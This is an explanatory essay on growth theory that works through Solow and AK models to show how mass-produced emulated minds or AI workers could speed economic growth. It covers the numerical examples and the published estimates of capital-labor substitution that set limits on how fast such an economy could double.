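# Economic growth when workers can be manufactured like capital

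## Why growth is slow when workers cannot be manufactured

Growth theory explains how fast an economy's output rises over the long run. In its standard models, the two main inputs to production are workers and physical capital, such as machines, buildings and tools. An economy can make more capital by investing more of its output, but investment barely affects how quickly it gains workers, who come from families and schools. Some economists have asked what the same models predict if firms can build a machine that does a person's whole job and then mass-produce it.

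The world economy could double every month once people can copy minds onto computers, the economist Robin Hanson wrote in Angle Journal's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015). In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he put the current doubling time at about 15 years. Recent growth has been slower. The International Monetary Fund measured world growth of 3.5 percent in 2025 and expects 3.1 percent in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At those rates, the economy doubles every 20 to 23 years.

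One rule converts between growth rates and doubling times. An economy that grows at a continuous rate g is e^(gt) times its original size after t years. It has doubled when gt equals 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, so:

doubling time = 0.693 / g

An economy growing 3 percent a year doubles in 23 years, and one that doubles in 15 years grows 4.6 percent a year. Doubling every month means a continuous growth rate of 0.693 × 12, or about 8.3 per year (830 percent). Continuous rates and ordinary annual percentages are nearly equal at 3 percent, but they differ greatly at this speed because twelve doublings in a year multiply the economy by 4,096.

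### Emulated minds as manufactured labor

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson describes how technicians would make one by scanning a brain finely enough to record the location and type of each part of each neuron, then combining the scan with models of how each kind of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. If the scan and the models are accurate enough, the emulation responds to any input as the original brain would, so it can do the original person's job. Hanson expected good enough scanners and computers within a few decades, but thought the models of neurons might take longer.

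In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes creating a second worker with the same memories, skills and habits by loading an existing emulation onto blank hardware. A firm could train one emulation intensively and then copy it a million times. Hanson roughly guesses that the first machine would cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy perhaps thousands or less. Like a truck, such a worker has a purchase price, a running cost and a production time, and a firm will order another whenever the work is worth more than the cost. The growth arithmetic does not settle whether an emulation is also a person with rights.

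The arithmetic also applies to machines other than emulations. Hanson thinks any machines that match people at most important mental tasks would do, and *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) applies the same kind of model to artificial intelligence in general. Here, a "copied worker" is an emulated mind or other machine that does a person's job and that its owner can duplicate by giving up some output. "Equipment" means all other capital, such as factories, tools, buildings and power plants.

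### How output depends on machines and workers

The standard account of growth without copied workers dates from 1956, when the economist Robert Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, described an economy that makes a single good. People consume part of it and save the rest, and whatever they save becomes equipment. A production function, the formula that gives total output from the amounts of each input, sums up the technology:

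Y = F(K, L)

Here Y is output per year, K is the stock of equipment and L is the number of workers. Solow assumed constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles output. He pointed out that this amounts to assuming that no scarce resource, such as land, limits production.

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with everything else held fixed. A competitive firm keeps hiring until one more worker adds only as much as the wage, so the wage settles at the marginal product of labor. In the same way, the rental price of equipment settles at the marginal product of equipment. The factor shares are the fractions of income that go to workers and to the owners of equipment. Each share equals the input's price times the number of units in use, divided by total output. Under constant returns to scale, the two shares add up to one.

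Growth economists often give the production function a particular shape, the Cobb–Douglas form:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

A is the level of technology, and α is a number between zero and one. The marginal product of equipment is αY/K. Multiplying by K gives αY, so α is the share of income that goes to the owners of equipment, however much equipment there is. Economists can therefore estimate α from national accounts. Hanson puts wages at about two thirds of income in rich countries, and Trammell and Korinek put the capital share at 33 percent, so α is about one third.

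The Cobb–Douglas form also fits the stable shares of income that went to capital and labor in the twentieth century. Jones and Romer (2010) list this among Nicholas Kaldor's "stylized facts" of growth, along with a stable ratio of capital to output and a stable return on capital. But Cobb–Douglas makes a strong assumption, that the elasticity of substitution between machines and people (roughly, how readily firms swap one for the other when prices change) is exactly one.

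### Why accumulation stalls

If the stock of equipment doubles while the number of workers and the technology stay fixed, output rises by a factor of 2^(1/3), or only about 26 percent, because the same people have to run all the machines. A second doubling of equipment brings output to 1.59 times its original level, and the economy needs eight times the original equipment to produce twice the original output.

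Meanwhile equipment wears out. If a fraction δ of it needs replacing each year (the depreciation rate) and people save a fraction s of output, then the stock changes each year by:

change in K = sY − δK

The number of machines that wear out and need replacing rises in proportion to the stock of machines, while output rises only as the cube root of the stock. Once the stock is large enough, all saving goes to replacing worn-out machines and growth stops. A population that saves more reaches a higher level of output before growth stops.

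Growth in the number of workers raises this ceiling. Solow tracked the amount of equipment per worker. When this ratio is low, each machine has many workers to run it and produces a lot, so saving is large relative to the existing stock and equipment grows faster than the workforce. As the ratio rises, output per machine falls and equipment growth slows until it matches workforce growth. If the ratio starts too high, it falls toward the same point. Once the ratio settles, total output grows as fast as the workforce, so output per worker stays constant.

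Rising output per worker therefore has to come from technology. The simplest way to include it is to suppose that each worker becomes more effective at a rate x per year, so that effective labor grows at n + x, where n is the growth rate of the workforce. On a steady path equipment and output both grow at some common rate g. Output growth is the average of the growth rates of the two inputs, weighted by their shares:

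g = αg + (1 − α)(n + x)

The solution is g = n + x, which includes neither the saving rate nor depreciation. Suppose technology instead multiplies the combined output of machines and workers, and improves at a rate a. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, then give long-run growth per worker as a/(1 − α). When α is one third, each percentage point of improvement yields 1.5 points of growth, because part of the extra output is invested in more machines.

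Growth is exponential at a constant rate because workers and technology, which both grow outside the cycle of saving and building, happen to grow at constant rates. Technology has improved steadily for a long time. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015) reports that output per person in the United States has grown at around 2 percent a year for nearly 150 years.

Treating the population growth rate as given is a simplification. In many models of the preindustrial past, higher output feeds more people, so in a sense the economy did make its own workers. But it made them slowly. In Jones's figures for Western Europe and the United States, population grew 0.28 percent a year between 1500 and 1820, a doubling time of about 250 years. Since then, incomes there have risen much faster than population.

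### A baseline economy in numbers

In a simple example, an economy produces one unit of output a year and owns equipment worth three years of output.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Output per year | 1 |
| Stock of equipment | 3 |
| Income of equipment owners | 1/3 |
| Income of workers | 2/3 |
| Saving, 24 percent of output | 0.24 |
| Depreciation, 5 percent of equipment | 0.15 |
| Net addition to equipment | 0.09 |
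| Growth rate, 0.09 / 3 | 3 percent a year |
| Doubling time | 23 years |

Saving of 0.24 less depreciation of 0.15 leaves 0.09 of new equipment, which is 3 percent of the stock, so equipment grows as fast as output and the ratio between them stays at 3. To grow at 3 percent, replace 5 percent of its equipment each year and keep that ratio, an economy must save (0.03 + 0.05) × 3 = 24 percent of output. Of the 3 percent growth, 1 percent comes from growth in the number of workers and 2 percent from technology. The marginal product of equipment is one third of output divided by the equipment stock of 3, or 11.1 percent a year, so owners earn 6.1 percent after depreciation.

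The ratio of 3 is Jones's figure for all public and private physical capital in the United States. Leaving out housing lowers it to 2, and counting only private capital outside housing lowers it to just over 1. The spread is wider still across countries and centuries. *Global Wealth Accumulation and Ownership Patterns, 1800-2025* (Bauluz, Brassac and colleagues, 2025) finds very large variations in both capital-output ratios and capital shares. The baseline is a reference point for comparisons, not a measurement of the world economy.

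If the workforce and technology stop growing while people keep saving 24 percent of output, output growth drops at once from 3 percent to 1 percent, because equipment still grows at 3 percent but accounts for only a third of production. Growth then fades toward zero. Equipment stops accumulating when it is worth 4.8 years of output, because saving then only covers depreciation. By then the stock of equipment has roughly doubled, from 3 to 6.1 times the original annual output, and output has risen by 26 percent. Even if people could live on nothing and reinvest all output, the economy would level off at about 2.6 times its original size.

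A higher saving rate raises growth only temporarily when the workforce and technology keep growing. If saving doubles to 48 percent, equipment growth jumps to 11 percent a year and output growth to 5.7 percent. Diminishing returns then gradually bring growth back to 3 percent, leaving output about 41 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) recalled how sharply this result differed from the earlier theory of Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar. Their models fixed the ratio of capital to output, so a country with idle labor could double its growth rate by doubling its saving rate. Solow had found this implausible before he worked out why.

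American data since 1948 are consistent with the newer theory. Output per hour in private business grew 2.5 percent a year between 1948 and 2013. Jones attributes 0.1 points of that growth to a rising ratio of capital to output, 0.3 to changes in the makeup of the workforce, including more education, and 2.0 to technology. The technology figure deserves some caution because it is a residual, which includes everything the measured inputs don't explain. The method also credits technology with the gains from equipment that better technology made affordable. Even so, the small contribution from capital makes it unlikely that Americans got richer mainly by saving a larger share of their income.

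All of this depends on the premise, which Solow put in a footnote to the 1956 paper, that "capital cannot be used to produce labor." He was explaining why a theorem about balanced growth, which he and Paul Samuelson had proved earlier, only seemed to conflict with the new model. The theorem covered economies in which every commodity helps to produce every other, while some versions of the new model have no balanced path. In the baseline economy, labor, which saving cannot increase, earns two thirds of all income. Saving could increase the number of copied workers, because a factory could build them from the same saved output that now buys only equipment.

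## AK growth: what changes when labor can be accumulated

In the baseline economy, savers can buy only equipment. If they can also buy copied workers, each for one year of a person's wage, duplicating the whole workforce costs two thirds of a year's output. To isolate the effect of copying, we hold technology and the number of people constant. Without copying, output then rises by 26 percent and stops.

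A new copy earns its owner a year's wage every year, so at first it returns 100 percent a year before depreciation. (The example ignores electricity and other running costs, which would lower the return.) Equipment returns only 11.1 percent, so savers put all their money into copies. As workers become more plentiful relative to machines, the wage falls and the return on machines rises. Eventually the two returns become equal, and savers have reason to buy both.

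### From equal returns to steady growth

The algebra is simplest when both stocks are in the same units. Let K be the value of equipment, and let M be the value of all workers, human and copied, at the cost of copying them. At the start K is 3 and M is 2/3. With B for the level of technology, output is:

Y = B × K^(1/3) × M^(2/3)

Output starts at 1, so B is 0.909. One more unit of spending on equipment adds Y/(3K) to annual output, and one more unit of spending on workers adds 2Y/(3M). The two are equal when M = 2K. The efficient stock is therefore one third equipment and two thirds workers, however large the economy is. If Z is the combined stock, then K is Z/3 and M is 2Z/3, so:

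Y = 0.909 × (Z/3)^(1/3) × (2Z/3)^(2/3) = 0.48 × Z

The exponents add up to one, so doubling the stock doubles output. Each dollar of stock produces 48 cents of output a year, however large the stock already is. Economists call this AK growth because they write output as Y = AK, where K is everything the economy can accumulate and A is output per unit of K, here 0.48 per year.

Saving adds sAZ to the stock each year and depreciation removes δZ. Dividing by Z gives:

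growth rate = sA − δ

With 24 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation, the baseline economy grows 0.24 × 0.48 − 0.05, or about 6.5 percent a year, and doubles every 10.6 years with no new technology and no additional people. Growth is slightly faster at first because savers don't have to pay to replace the human workers. If the economy reinvests all its output, it grows 43 percent a year and doubles in about 1.6 years. With a fixed workforce, full reinvestment raised output to only 2.6 times its original level.

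Copying workers keeps growth from stalling, but it does not by itself make the economy double every month. Monthly doubling requires a growth rate of 8.3 per year, 19 times the fastest rate in this example. Even if all output is saved, a stock that produces 48 cents a year per dollar of its value takes about two years to produce its own value.

A higher A can raise the growth rate. Cheaper copies of workers raise A, but less than proportionally, because equipment costs as much as before. Halving the cost of a copy raises A by 59 percent.

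| Cost of a copy, in years of wages | A, per year | Growth at 24 percent saving | Doubling time with full reinvestment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 2.3 percent | 2.7 years |
| 1 | 0.48 | 6.5 percent | 1.6 years |
| 1/2 | 0.76 | 13 percent | 1 year |
| 1/4 | 1.21 | 24 percent | 7 months |

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, made a similar calculation with American figures. They calculated that the economy could grow more than 30 percent a year without any technological progress if a digital worker cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. They also estimated that enough hardware to match the computation in a human brain cost about $15,000, and at that price a saving rate of about 20 percent is enough. The threshold is comparable in the baseline economy, which reaches 30 percent growth when a copy costs about a fifth of a year's wage.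 But the $15,000 estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain and covers only computing and electricity. Workers who also need robot bodies would cost more.

The durability of copied workers matters as much as their price. With a saving rate of 24 percent, the combined stock of equipment and copied workers grows only if less than about 11.5 percent of it wears out each year. Equipment that loses 5 percent of its value a year is well below that limit. But if copied workers lost 20 percent a year, average depreciation across the stock would be around 14 percent, and accumulation alone could no longer keep the economy growing.

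Output can be proportional to the capital stock even if investors do not split their money perfectly between ordinary capital and machines that replace workers. Prettner (2017), in *A Note on the Implications of Automation for Economic Growth*, added such machines to a standard model of accumulation and found that growth could continue forever without technological progress. Heer and Irmen (2019), in *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Labor Share*, objected that the two kinds of capital in that model could earn different returns. Savers can store wealth equally well in either, so they would move money until the returns matched. This correction changes the baseline numbers only a little. If savers always put half their money into each kind, output would still end up proportional to the stock, with A at 0.45 instead of 0.48.

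Heer and Irmen also found that the model greatly overestimates the fall in labor's share of American income over the previous 50 years. The model describes automation so far poorly, probably because most machines have taken over particular tasks rather than whole jobs.

### When firms start building copies

Even if copied workers are technically possible, nobody builds them until they pay. An owner compares the yearly return on a copy with the return on the same money spent on equipment. If the two wear out equally fast, the condition for building copies is:

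wage / cost of a copy > return on equipment

In the baseline, equipment returns 11.1 percent, or one ninth, so a copy pays if it costs less than nine years of wages. Trammell and Korinek write the same condition in terms of the stock of equipment:

K/L > c × α/(1 − α)

Here c is the cost of a copy. When α, equipment's share of income, is one third, firms start building copies once equipment per worker is worth more than half the cost of a copy.

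Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* described this kind of switch in 2001. In its model, computers keep getting cheaper, and investors buy no machine workers until the return on them catches up with the return on ordinary computers. After that, competition among investors keeps the two returns equal. But Hanson assumed diminishing returns to all inputs together, so the resulting economy is not an AK economy.

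Rising wages could also trigger the change, even if copies never get cheaper. In the baseline, technology raises wages 2 percent a year while the return on equipment stays the same. Suppose people already know how to make copies, but one costs 18 years of wages. Wages double in 35 years, so if the cost of a copy hasn't changed, it then equals nine years of wages and the copy is worth building. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines able to do all work can be built at any finite cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable.

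That conclusion depends on the cost of making a copy staying fixed while wages rise. In the model, a copy is made from the same output as everything else, and output gets cheaper relative to labor as wages grow. If making a copy took years of work by human technicians, its cost would rise with wages, and the switch would come later or not at all.

Copying workers may be profitable without sustaining growth. With a saving rate of 24 percent, the baseline economy can keep growing through accumulation alone only if a copy costs less than about 3.5 years of wages. If a copy costs between 3.5 and nine years of wages, firms build copies but the economy still levels off. At six years of wages, for example, output levels off at about 1.9 times its original level, compared with 1.26 times without copying.

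Sasaki (2022), in *Growth with Automation Capital and Declining Population*, found the same pattern by varying the saving rate. If saving is low, firms build no machine workers. At intermediate rates they build some, but output per person stops growing. If saving is high, output per person grows indefinitely. Assuming 7 percent depreciation and a Japanese population falling 0.19 percent a year, Sasaki calculated that lasting growth requires a saving rate above 12.5 percent. Japanese households save about 10 percent, so on these figures growth would stop. At 15 percent, output per person would grow 1.3 percent a year.

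The Japanese figures are only an illustration. The price of one unit of output per machine worker is an assumption of the model, and a different price would move the threshold. The household saving rate also leaves out what companies save.

### Surge, steady growth and acceleration

An economy that starts building copies can grow much faster than 6.5 percent for a while. The first copies are worth the most because the economy has plenty of machines and few workers. If owners in the baseline economy could turn existing machines into workers at no cost, output would immediately rise by 76 percent.

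Owners can't do that, so they stop replacing worn-out equipment and spend all their savings on copies. In the baseline, output at first grows about 22 percent a year. After about eight years, the workforce is worth twice as much as the equipment, output is nearly three times its original level, and growth has slowed to around 7 percent. Growth then approaches the AK rate. Projecting first-year growth forward would badly overestimate growth in the second decade.

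Wages fall during the surge. By its end, a worker in the baseline earns 48 percent of the old wage, because a copy costs one year of the old wage and now returns 48 percent of that cost each year. Further accumulation does not raise wages again, because savers add workers and equipment at the same rate. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result for an economy in which computers can do all work. People still earn a wage, but it can't exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace them. As output grows and wages do not, labor's share of income falls toward zero.

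The AK growth rate is constant because A is constant. If technology keeps improving, A rises and growth accelerates. Suppose the output of any given mix of workers and equipment rises 1.33 percent a year, the rate that produced the original 2 percent growth in output per worker. After the surge, the baseline economy would then grow 7.9 percent a year at first and 9.5 percent ten years later. In a more dramatic illustration from Trammell and Korinek, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second. Growth accelerates even faster if technology improves more quickly in a larger economy, which depends on returns to scale in research.

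Erdil and Besiroglu treat the surge, the growing stock of digital workers and the feedback from technology as separate arguments for explosive growth. Each argument can be right or wrong regardless of the others. Rapid automation can cause a surge even if growth is slow afterward, and a stock of copied workers can expand at a steady rate without any research.

### Older versions of the model

The idea that an economy can reproduce all its own inputs is much older than the idea of copying minds. The HET Website, which covers the history of economic thought, lists John von Neumann's 1937 model among the early theories of steady growth in a multi-sector economy. Von Neumann asked how fast a set of production processes could expand if all goods grew at the same rate. Labor did not limit growth in the model because workers were available to any process that produced enough to feed them.

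The formula sA − δ goes back to Harrod and Domar, whose models needed idle labor to run the new machines. Aghion and Howitt (2008) point out in *The AK Model* that if equipment keeps growing faster than the population, the idle workers run out, and the economy can then grow only as fast as its workforce.

In 1962 Marvin Frankel avoided this limit without making labor reproducible. Firms in Frankel's model learn as they invest, and what one firm learns makes the others more productive. If this effect exactly offsets the diminishing returns to equipment, output becomes proportional to capital. Paul Romer published a related model in 1986, in which households choose how much to save. But Romer (1990) withdrew the claim that accumulation alone drives long-run growth. The data suggested that investment did not cause enough technological change to offset diminishing returns.

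*Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth* (Rebelo 1990) contains the closest earlier model to the copied-worker economy. In its simplest version, every input is reproducible, and output is a constant times the stock of those inputs. A fuller version has two kinds of capital, equipment and human skill, and people use both to produce more of each. Growth can continue indefinitely with constant returns to scale. However, workers in the model accumulate skill without limit, while real people have limited time to learn and eventually retire. A firm that copies workers only needs more of them at the same skill level.

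Rebelo also showed that growth can continue if there is a "core" of capital goods whose production does not use land or any other fixed input, directly or indirectly. If consumer goods need land, their output grows more slowly than the capital stock, but it keeps growing.

### Does the result just assume constant returns to capital?

Critics of AK models have long said that the models assume their conclusion. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, wrote that the new growth theory had begun by finding special ways to assume constant returns to capital, and called this "a very nonrobust assumption." In Frankel's model, growth fades to zero if the learning effect is slightly too weak and accelerates without limit if it is slightly too strong. The model doesn't explain why the effect should have exactly the strength needed for steady growth.

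The evidence from ordinary economies supports the critics. In an AK world, a poor region with the same saving rate and technology as a rich one would never catch up, because both would grow at the same rate. Aghion and Howitt point out that American states that were poorer in 1880 grew faster over the following 120 years. They also cite estimates by Mankiw, Romer and Weil that equipment and human skill each have an exponent of about one third, which leaves a third for raw labor, so an economy that accumulates both equipment and skill would still face diminishing returns.

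The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) extends the objection to AI. It calls the forecasts of explosive growth a trivial consequence of "knife-edge" conditions, because diminishing returns eventually set in again if the exponent on capital is even slightly below one.

But copying workers gives an exponent of one without the learning effect Frankel needed, which had to be exactly the right size to make up for the workers that savers couldn't buy. In Solow's model, the exponents on equipment (one third) and labor (two thirds) already add up to one, and copying lets the economy accumulate labor as well as equipment. A firm can then double its output by building a second factory with the same machines and staff. Mankiw, Romer and Weil's estimates fit this argument too, because the missing third belongs to raw labor, which copying would also make reproducible.

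The argument also holds for production functions other than Cobb–Douglas. Restrepo starts from any smooth production function with constant returns and diminishing returns to each kind of work, and assumes that computers can do every kind at some finite cost. If every kind is essential to growth, computers eventually do some of each. An hour of human work is then worth the computing power it saves, so human labor and computing power can be added into a single stock. Under constant returns, output is proportional to that stock. Because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, this result supports the proportionality but not any particular growth rate.

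Output can also become proportional to capital because of how firms choose which tasks to automate. In a model by Ikeshita, an economist at Kyushu University, it approaches proportionality when firms automate the number of tasks that minimizes their costs. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, found that an economy can behave like an AK economy even before machines can do every task. If automation runs far enough ahead of the supply of machines, there are more than enough people for the tasks that only people can do. The rest work alongside machines on tasks that either can do, so one more machine adds as much output as one more person. This may not last, because workers for the human-only tasks can become scarce again as machines accumulate.

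The Foundation for American Innovation article also compares AI workers with Qatar's migrant laborers, arguing that an almost unlimited supply makes one more worker worth very little. This does happen when employers add workers but not equipment, and it is why wages fall by half in the baseline. But as the return on workers falls, the return on equipment rises and savers go back to building machines, so diminishing returns to workers alone do not imply diminishing returns to workers and equipment together.

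Constant returns to all inputs is still an assumption, and copying workers doesn't guarantee it. A second factory also needs a site, energy and raw materials, and if any of these can't be expanded, the exponents on the reproducible inputs add up to less than one. Growth from accumulation alone would then eventually stop, as critics argue, but that could take a very long time. If the exponents added up to 0.95, each doubling of these inputs would reduce output per unit of input by only about 3 percent.

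## How well copied workers can stand in for equipment

The copied-worker economy's growth rate of 6.5 percent a year depends on using a Cobb–Douglas production function, in which the elasticity of substitution is one. This elasticity, written σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. If wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of renting machines, firms use about 5 percent more machines per worker when σ is 0.5 and about 20 percent more when σ is 2. Economists call two inputs gross complements if σ is below one and gross substitutes if it is above one.

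To vary σ, economists use the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, which Solow introduced in 1956. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, give a version that starts from a known economy. Without its terms for technology, it is:

Y = Y₀ × [α(K/K₀)^ρ + (1 − α)(L/L₀)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y₀, K₀ and L₀ are output, equipment and workers at the start, and α is the share of income that equipment earns at the start. In the baseline economy, Y₀ is 1, K₀ is 3 and α is one third. As σ approaches one, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. At σ = 0, production requires equipment and workers in a fixed ratio, so extra workers are useless without extra machines. Because the formula is anchored to a starting point, economies with different values of σ begin identical and diverge only when the mix of inputs changes.

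### Fixed human workers and copied workers

Growth theorists usually ask about σ between capital and human workers, whose number saving cannot increase. If that σ is 0.5, the baseline workforce can never produce more than 1.5 times its original output, even with unlimited free machines. If σ is above one, there is no ceiling. Machines then fill in for missing workers well enough that output per unit of equipment never falls below a floor:

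lowest output per unit of equipment = (Y₀/K₀) × α^(σ/(σ − 1))

This is why economists treat σ above one as the condition for capital to sustain growth on its own. But the floor also has to be high enough for saving to outpace depreciation. At σ = 2, a dollar of equipment in the baseline economy eventually produces only 3.7 cents a year, while 5 cents wears out, so growth stops even if people reinvest everything. Full reinvestment sustains growth only if σ is above about 2.4. With 24 percent saving, no value is high enough. Even if machines were perfectly interchangeable with people, a dollar of equipment would produce 11.1 cents a year, and people would save 2.7 cents of that, less than the 5 cents that wears out.

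Solow's 1956 paper gives an example with σ = 2 where capital per worker grows forever, but only if people save enough. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) raises a similar objection to the prediction that AI will push labor's share of income to zero through endless accumulation. Capital keeps accumulating only if its return always exceeds depreciation plus the return savers require for waiting. Rapid progress raises depreciation, because each new generation of AI makes the previous one less valuable, and this makes the condition harder to meet.

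Improving technology can overcome the obstacle. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, simulated an economy with a constant workforce, a σ of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10 percent more productive every year, which keeps raising the floor. Growth exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years, and by year 80 wages are rising 200 percent a year. Hanson noted in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. With σ below one in the same model, labor becomes the bottleneck and growth in output per person falls to zero, no matter how fast computers improve.

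Copied workers remove the bottleneck in a different way, because savers can buy more of whichever input is scarce. The relevant σ is then the one between equipment and workers of any kind, human or copied. It can differ greatly from σ between capital and humans, as it does in the model Trammell and Korinek use for this case. Robots in the model do exactly what humans do, and equipment combines with the total labor of robots and humans in the Cobb–Douglas form. Once robots are worth building, capital as a whole (equipment and robots together) becomes a perfect substitute for human labor at the margin, so σ between capital and humans is infinite, although σ between equipment and workers is still one.

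An economy that can build both equipment and workers can grow through accumulation at any value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between them. If a copied worker costs one year of wages, then in the least favorable case, σ = 0, producing one unit of output a year requires equipment worth 3 and workers worth 2/3. Each dollar of equipment and workers therefore produces 27 cents of output a year. With 24 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation, the economy grows 1.5 percent a year indefinitely. It grows 3.6 percent a year at σ = 0.5 and 6.5 percent at σ = 1.

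Chilarescu (2025), in *Elasticity of substitution and general model of economic growth*, found the same pattern in an economy where, as in Rebelo's, both equipment and human skill accumulate. In earlier single-sector models, growth lasted only if σ was at least one. When a separate education sector produces skill, growth lasts whether σ is above or below one, and a higher σ makes it faster.

### A speed limit set by equipment

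Let σ be the elasticity of substitution between workers and equipment. Cheaper copies can raise growth without limit if σ is 1, but not if it is below 1, because then each machine can use only so much extra labor.

As copies get cheaper, firms assign more of them to each machine, and L/L₀ grows much larger than K/K₀. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so the term for workers in the CES formula shrinks toward zero. The remaining term gives:

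Y = Y₀ × [α(K/K₀)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = Y₀ × α^(1/ρ) × K/K₀

Since 1/ρ equals −σ/(1 − σ), dividing by K gives the most that a unit of equipment can produce:

highest output per unit of equipment = (Y₀/K₀) × α^(−σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, and α is one third, so unlimited workers triple what each machine produces. A dollar of equipment then yields a dollar of output a year, up from 33 cents. If copies are free, the economy can spend all its output on equipment. It then grows at 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 per year and doubles in about nine months.

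Real copies would cost something. If a copy costs c years of wages, and the baseline economy divides its spending between equipment and copies as efficiently as possible, each dollar of the combined stock produces:

A = [3^(1 − 2σ) + (2/3) × c^(1 − σ)]^(−1/(1 − σ))

Setting c to zero gives the speed limit again. The table shows doubling times for the baseline economy with all output reinvested, no new technology and 5 percent depreciation.

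| σ between equipment and workers | Highest output per machine, compared with today | Doubling time, free copies | Doubling time, copies at a week's wage | Doubling time, copies at a year's wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × | 2.4 years | 2.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 0.3 | 1.6 × | 1.4 years | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |
| 0.5 | 3 × | 9 months | 11 months | 2.2 years |
| 0.6 | 5.2 × | 5 months | 7 months | 2.1 years |
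| 0.75 | 27 × | 28 days | 4 months | 1.9 years |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | 38 days | 1.6 years |

These results are illustrative and depend on the baseline's round numbers. In the American figures that leave out housing, equipment is worth two years of output instead of three. If it still earned a third of income, the limit at σ = 0.5 would then be about six months instead of nine.

When copies are expensive, σ makes only a modest difference. At a year's wage per copy, the doubling time ranges from 1.6 to 3.1 years across the table. σ matters much more when copies are very cheap. At σ = 0.5, copies that cost a week's wage earn only 8 percent of all income and nearly all the spending goes to equipment, so making copies even cheaper would hardly speed up growth.

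The baseline economy cannot double monthly unless σ is at least about 0.75. At that value, copies would have to cost almost nothing. If each copy cost a day's wage, the economy would take 73 days to double. At σ = 1, the economy could double monthly with copies that cost about five days' wages.

The formula is not a useful guide to what is possible when σ is close to one. At σ = 0.9, under the formula, each machine could produce nearly 20,000 times as much as today and the economy could double in under an hour. Something else would limit growth long before that. A small error in σ therefore matters much more when σ is near one than when it is near zero.

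All the doubling times in the table also assume that nobody consumes anything. If people save 24 percent of output, as in the baseline, free copies let the economy double every 3.6 years at σ = 0.5 and about every nine years at σ = 0.3. At σ = 0 it would grow 3 percent a year, the same as the original economy, because saving adds to equipment at that rate.

### Estimates of σ

Economists have estimated σ between capital and human labor for more than sixty years. A common method starts from the rental price of capital, which competition keeps equal to capital's marginal product. With a CES production function, this gives a straight-line relationship:

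log(Y/K) = constant + σ × log(rental price of capital)

When the rental price of capital rises by one percent relative to the price of output, firms use fewer machines, and output per unit of capital rises by σ percent. Economists can therefore use data on firms, industries or countries to estimate σ as the slope of the line relating the logarithm of output per unit of capital to the logarithm of this relative price. The same method works with output per worker and wages. Other studies estimate the production function directly, or estimate it together with both of these relationships.

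Estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, vary with the method used. Gechert and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from 121 published studies. Those based on the equation relating capital to its rental price average about 0.5, while those based on the equation relating labor to wages average 1.1. The average across all studies is 0.9, close enough to one that Cobb–Douglas looks like a reasonable approximation.

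But the published average is probably too high. A negative σ makes no economic sense, so researchers who get one tend to look for another specification. They have no similar reason to discard an estimate that is too high by the same amount, so noisy studies push the average up. Gechert and colleagues found that less precise studies do report larger values. They calculated that a positive estimate is six times as likely to be published as a negative one. Estimates also cluster just above the usual threshold for statistical significance, with 30 in a narrow band above it and 9 in the matching band below.

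Correcting for this selection lowers the average from 0.9 to 0.5, and several correction methods give similar answers. Gechert and colleagues then gave more weight to the studies they considered better designed. They argue that comparing industries is safer than comparing countries, because countries with high wages also tend to have more efficient production, which can make σ look larger than it is. They also preferred studies that use the equation for capital. With these adjustments the average falls to 0.3, and the 95 percent confidence interval has an upper limit of 0.6.

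Gechert and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of preferred methods is partly a matter of judgment, so the case for 0.3 is weaker than the case for a value below one. About a fifth of the published estimates are above one. Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate, among the best known, is around 1.3 and would help explain why labor's share of income has fallen in many countries. Later researchers traced this high value partly to biases in the method.

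If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between equipment and copied workers is also between 0.3 and 0.6, the baseline economy could double no faster than every 5 to 17 months, even if copies were free and reinvestment were full. The uncorrected average of 0.9 would imply no meaningful limit.

Nordhaus instead used σ as one of six tests of whether the economy is approaching explosive growth. If capital is going to take over production while the number of workers stays fixed, σ between capital and labor should be above one. Nordhaus concluded that it was close to one and that the data could not reliably show whether it was above or below. The σ between information technology and other inputs appeared to be above one, although it may have been below one for computers and similar equipment since 2000. Nordhaus called the result ambiguous. Of the other five tests, three were negative and two were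 weakly positive. Extrapolating the two positive trends put growth of 20 percent a year about a century or more away.

The substitution test reveals little about an economy with copied workers, because it measures how well past machines replaced people, and a copied worker would be a new kind of machine. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which AI systems learn tasks from the data that production generates, and capital gradually takes over more of those tasks. Capital and labor are perfect substitutes within each task, but the tasks can be strong complements to one another. Growth in the model eventually becomes explosive, even though capital and labor as a whole need not be gross substitutes at any point. A σ below one today therefore does not rule out explosive growth later.

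### From small changes to a vast supply of copies

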